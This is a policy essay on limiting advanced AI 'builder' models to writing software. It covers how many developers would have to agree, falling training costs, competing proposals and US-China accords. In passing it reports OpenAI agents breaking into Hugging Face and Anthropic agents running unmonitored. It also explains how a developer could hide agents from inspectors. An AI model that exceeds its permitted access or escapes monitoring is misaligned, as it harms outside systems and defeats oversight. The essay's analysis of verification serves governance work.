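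A developer that copied Glasswing could get more from the same head start by paying people to work through bug reports and write fixes. Anthropic has announced up to $135 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations, and it has engaged the six firms that check its findings. Maintainers can use credits to have Claude draft a patch, and a few of the patches it suggested to curl were almost exactly right. More often, Stenberg's team had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. When he described the 45 reports in November, 11 of the bugs still needed that work.

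## How many developers would have to agree

The number of developers who have to join the adopter depends on what people are trying to protect and how long it takes to protect it. Mozilla repaired Firefox so quickly in 2026 that it hardly mattered whether other developers held back, but the volunteer-run projects would have needed several of them to wait.

### Who could catch up in time

The *smallest sufficient group* is everyone who could have a builder model before the protective tools are in place. If they all follow the restriction, no unrestrained actor has an equal model until the tools are working. In the earlier notation, an outsider belongs to the group if its fastest route to a model (theft, distillation or independent development) takes less time than writing the tool and installing it:

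min(*s*, *d*, *b*) < *W* + *U*

The group that would have to agree differs for each tool, depending on the length of the wait. The messaging company needed 11 weeks, so its group in 2026 might contain the leading American developers and any intelligence service that could steal the weights by then. The water company needed 405 weeks to replace the chips in its pumps, so its group contains everyone who could catch up in nearly eight years, including companies that don't exist yet. If no tool can stop an attack, the wait never ends and the group eventually includes anyone who can get a model.

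Some members of the group depend on models that others develop. If a company that publishes its weights joins the agreement and keeps them private, a criminal gang that relied on downloading them no longer has to agree. Better security does the same for people who would steal models. Negotiators should therefore start with the developers whose models other people download or copy. In 2026 these included Moonshot and other publishers of open models, as well as OpenAI and Google. Because open models were about four months behind, an agreement among American companies alone would have gained about four months, or somewhat longer if it left Chinese developers with less to distil.

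Fewer parties would have to agree if governments made the agreement, because a law covers every developer in the country. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, says the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate about nine-tenths of it. But this helps only while the remaining tenth is too little to train a builder model.

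### What falling costs do to the group

Suppose a builder model costs $1 billion to train today. As training methods improve, later developers can reach the same ability with less computing power.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They placed 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe but used different amounts of computing power, so they show how much ability the extra computing buys. On average, multiplying the computing power by *e* (about 2.7) raised a model's ability by 0.168 points. Meanwhile, the best models were improving by 0.297 points a year more than their extra computing power could explain. To get that gain from computing power alone, a developer would have needed

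*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much of it. In other words, the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

Sixfold is the central estimate, and the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Much of that spread comes from Llama 3.1, which by itself implies a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues regard that figure with suspicion but had no strong reason to exclude the model. Their separate estimate, based on the models that used computing power most efficiently, has a central rate of ninefold and a range from threefold to fortyfold. A threefold fall, the bottom of that range, is therefore a cautious assumption.

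| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| Sixfold | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million |
| Fiftyfold | $20 million | $400,000 | $8,000 |

The table assumes that the price of computing stays the same, because Ho and colleagues measured computing power, not dollars. They counted only the final training run, but a developer would also have to pay for staff and failed experiments. On the other hand, they excluded distilled models, and a developer that copies someone else's model may spend less.

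If renting a chip costs $2 an hour (an invented price), $1 billion pays for about 217,000 chips for 96 days. Three years later, a developer could train the same model in the same time with about 8,000 chips at the threefold rate or 1,000 at the sixfold rate. A government would probably notice a project using 217,000 chips but could easily overlook one using 1,000.

By then the leading developers will have much better models, but the three-year-old one will still be able to do everything that made it dangerous when it was new. About 25,000 of the water company's 40,000 pumps and valves will still have their old chips.

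More than one developer would already have had to agree when Ho and colleagues wrote. The ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another, while the best score was rising by 0.55 points a year. By that measure, the tenth model was a little over four months behind the first.

### Three proposals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would ban only AI that combines autonomy, generality and very high intelligence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes most of what remains as tool AI. A program that bids at auctions is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo was superhuman but could only play Go. Systems with two of the three features, such as a capable general system that only answers questions, would need careful management but could remain legal.

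Aguirre's rule would therefore permit a builder model, which is general and capable, as long as nobody made it autonomous. Making it autonomous takes only a page of code. His proposal includes two safeguards that the restriction lacks. Caps on computing power would keep every permitted system well short of superintelligence, and strict limits on publishing weights would stop people from downloading a powerful model and removing its safety measures.

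*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (2025), proposes stopping development earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications. Nobody would have to keep a far more capable builder model from acting, because training one would be banned.

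In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for much less. He wants companies to slow down enough to make their models safe, but not to stop training. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each leading company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

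| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Everyone with enough chips to exceed the caps | A coalition led by the US and China | Leading companies, then democratic governments, then China as far as possible |
| What people check | Computing power, and whether a system has features such as an off-switch | The scale of training, and research | Safety practices, training methods and incidents |
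| What a defector faces | Controls on its chips | Prosecution for a company; for a country, whatever pressure the coalition will apply | A report by the evaluators, and penalties only if governments pass laws |
| Whether agents are allowed | Yes, unless they are also general and highly capable | Yes, if they count as current, safe applications | Yes |

Only Aguirre's plan sets a limit based partly on autonomy. The others limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it advances, and leave developers free to run their existing models as agents.

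All three struggle to deal with a country that cheats. Aguirre wants the US government to develop security mechanisms inside chips, building on its export controls. These could deny computing power to a country that buys its chips abroad, but not to one that makes its own. In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for a global shutdown and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This threat might deter a government, but it could also start a war. Amodei relies partly on preventing China from gaining an advantage in the first place. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against theft and distillation.

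Countries without leading developers could impose a milder penalty. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union. These countries would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted safety tests and independent audits. This could persuade a company that wants to sell agents to Indian banks, but it would not affect a military laboratory that sells nothing.

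### What an inspector could see

A billion-dollar training run is hard to hide because it needs as much electricity as a town and a building full of chips that somebody has made and delivered. Large data centres also give off a great deal of heat and are easy to photograph. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion piece, is too pessimistic about them when it concludes that nobody could verify an agreement with China because AI gives off no gas for satellites to detect. But a photograph doesn't show what the chips are being used for, which is what the restriction would govern.

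In the railway example, the builder model performs the same calculation whether its command goes into a file for a person to read or to a harness that runs it. Measurements of the chips' activity would be the same in both cases, so an inspector has to find out where the command goes.

One way to detect a harness is to read all of the model's inputs and outputs. It would be obvious because each input would contain the result of the previous command. But neither customers nor the developer would want a foreign inspector to read these records, which would also contain customers' secrets and the developer's methods.

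*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. Data centres that train leading models would publish their architectures and methods, while those that serve customers would stay private. This suits his aim of slowing automated AI research so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. It would not work for restricting AI to building software, because customers' agents would run in the private data centres.

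Physical isolation would be easier to check. The builder model could run in a building with no connection to any outside network, and programs could leave only on a drive that inspectors had examined. Inspectors could look for cables and radio equipment without reading anybody's secrets, and could then be fairly sure that this copy of the model was not acting as an agent.

Inspectors who check a sealed building would not know whether the developer has other copies of the model elsewhere. Weights that take up one terabyte fit on a portable drive, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A developer could show inspectors the sealed building while using a second copy to run agents in an office across the city. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for small groups of chips everywhere, which gets harder as more people own them.

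Evaluators who work inside the company have a better chance of noticing a second copy because they can read the harness code and talk to the engineers. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access Amodei promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Even full access might not be enough. OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise an alert about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic discovered its unmonitored agents only by accident. There is no sign that either company was trying to deceive an inspector, and a developer that wanted to run agents in secret would be harder to catch.

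Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend that the United States speed up work on such technology now, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. Without this technology, governments will probably agree to limit the size of training runs, which they can observe, and trust what each developer says about its use of agents.

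### How far agreement had gone by December 2026

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

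The statement calls for the ability to slow down, but it commits nobody to doing so and places no limit on agents. Its signers agreed on little else. John Schulman, of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the arrangements themselves before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer, of Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

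Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September essay. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Before the end of the month, though, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That channel might have helped if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from running them.

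On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

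The accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, which would cover the July attack on Hugging Face. It would still leave companies free to deploy agents that buy shares, run factories or do anything else their owners intend.

The closest thing to a limit on agents is an agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This extends a November 2024 agreement between the two countries not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. But "major" is open to interpretation, and the agreement does not affect companies that sell agents to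 shops and hospitals.

The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying only that the countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. It is not clear whether the dialogue announced in September has also met.

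Also in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These limits could restrict one of the most important jobs companies give to agents. They are still only a proposal, and nobody has agreed to the wider rule that builder models may write programs but never act.

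### Whether part of an agreement is worth having

Suppose a rival company could have an equal model after one month, a publisher of open models after four, a government programme after nine and a university after 30. If none of them agrees to hold back, the lead time is one month. If the rival joins, it rises to four months, and if the publisher also joins, it rises to nine. But if the publisher and the government programme join without the rival, the lead time is still one month. Each new member lengthens the lead only if everyone faster has already joined, although slower members still reduce the number of developers not holding back later on.

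An agreement among the fastest developers could therefore be useful even if it never included the university. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about 100 a month of the flaws Anthropic reported. At that pace, having nine months instead of four would have let them patch about 500 more. Amodei thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, and spent it on safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

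The opposing view is that an agreement slows only those who keep it. Dossier compares a deal with China to the Paris climate agreement, under which, it argues, the United States accepted immediate cuts while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. It predicts that a pacing agreement would slow "exactly one country: ours". Fist and colleagues also take this danger seriously, and one of their five tests for any policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.

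Secret cheating is a bigger problem for this restriction than for a limit on training, because running agents is easier to hide than building a huge data centre. How much it hurts companies that comply depends on the work. A company that follows the restriction and builds tax software loses little if a rival secretly uses agents, since an agent can't improve on the correct answer. If the company builds negotiation software instead, it may lose its customers before anyone proves that the rival is cheating.

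Developers can protect themselves with a conditional promise, which takes effect only when named rivals have made the same promise and ends if one of them breaks it, so nobody has to go first. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that reason would no longer apply if those states joined. A clear answer would show other developers whether he objects to any pause or only to pausing alone. A conditional promise protects its members only from cheating they can detect, so a promise to restrict AI to building software would still need inspectors who can tell an AI that only builds software from one that acts as an agent.

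Harris expects a serious agreement only after a disaster. He thinks a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. But he thinks Trump and Xi might deal with each other directly if an AI system had, for example, cut off electricity to 93 million people for a month and caused two million deaths. Fear after such a disaster could overcome many of the objections to holding back, but the agreement would come late. If costs fall sixfold a year and the disaster happens three years after the first builder model, the two presidents will have to restrain everyone who can rent a thousand chips for about three months.
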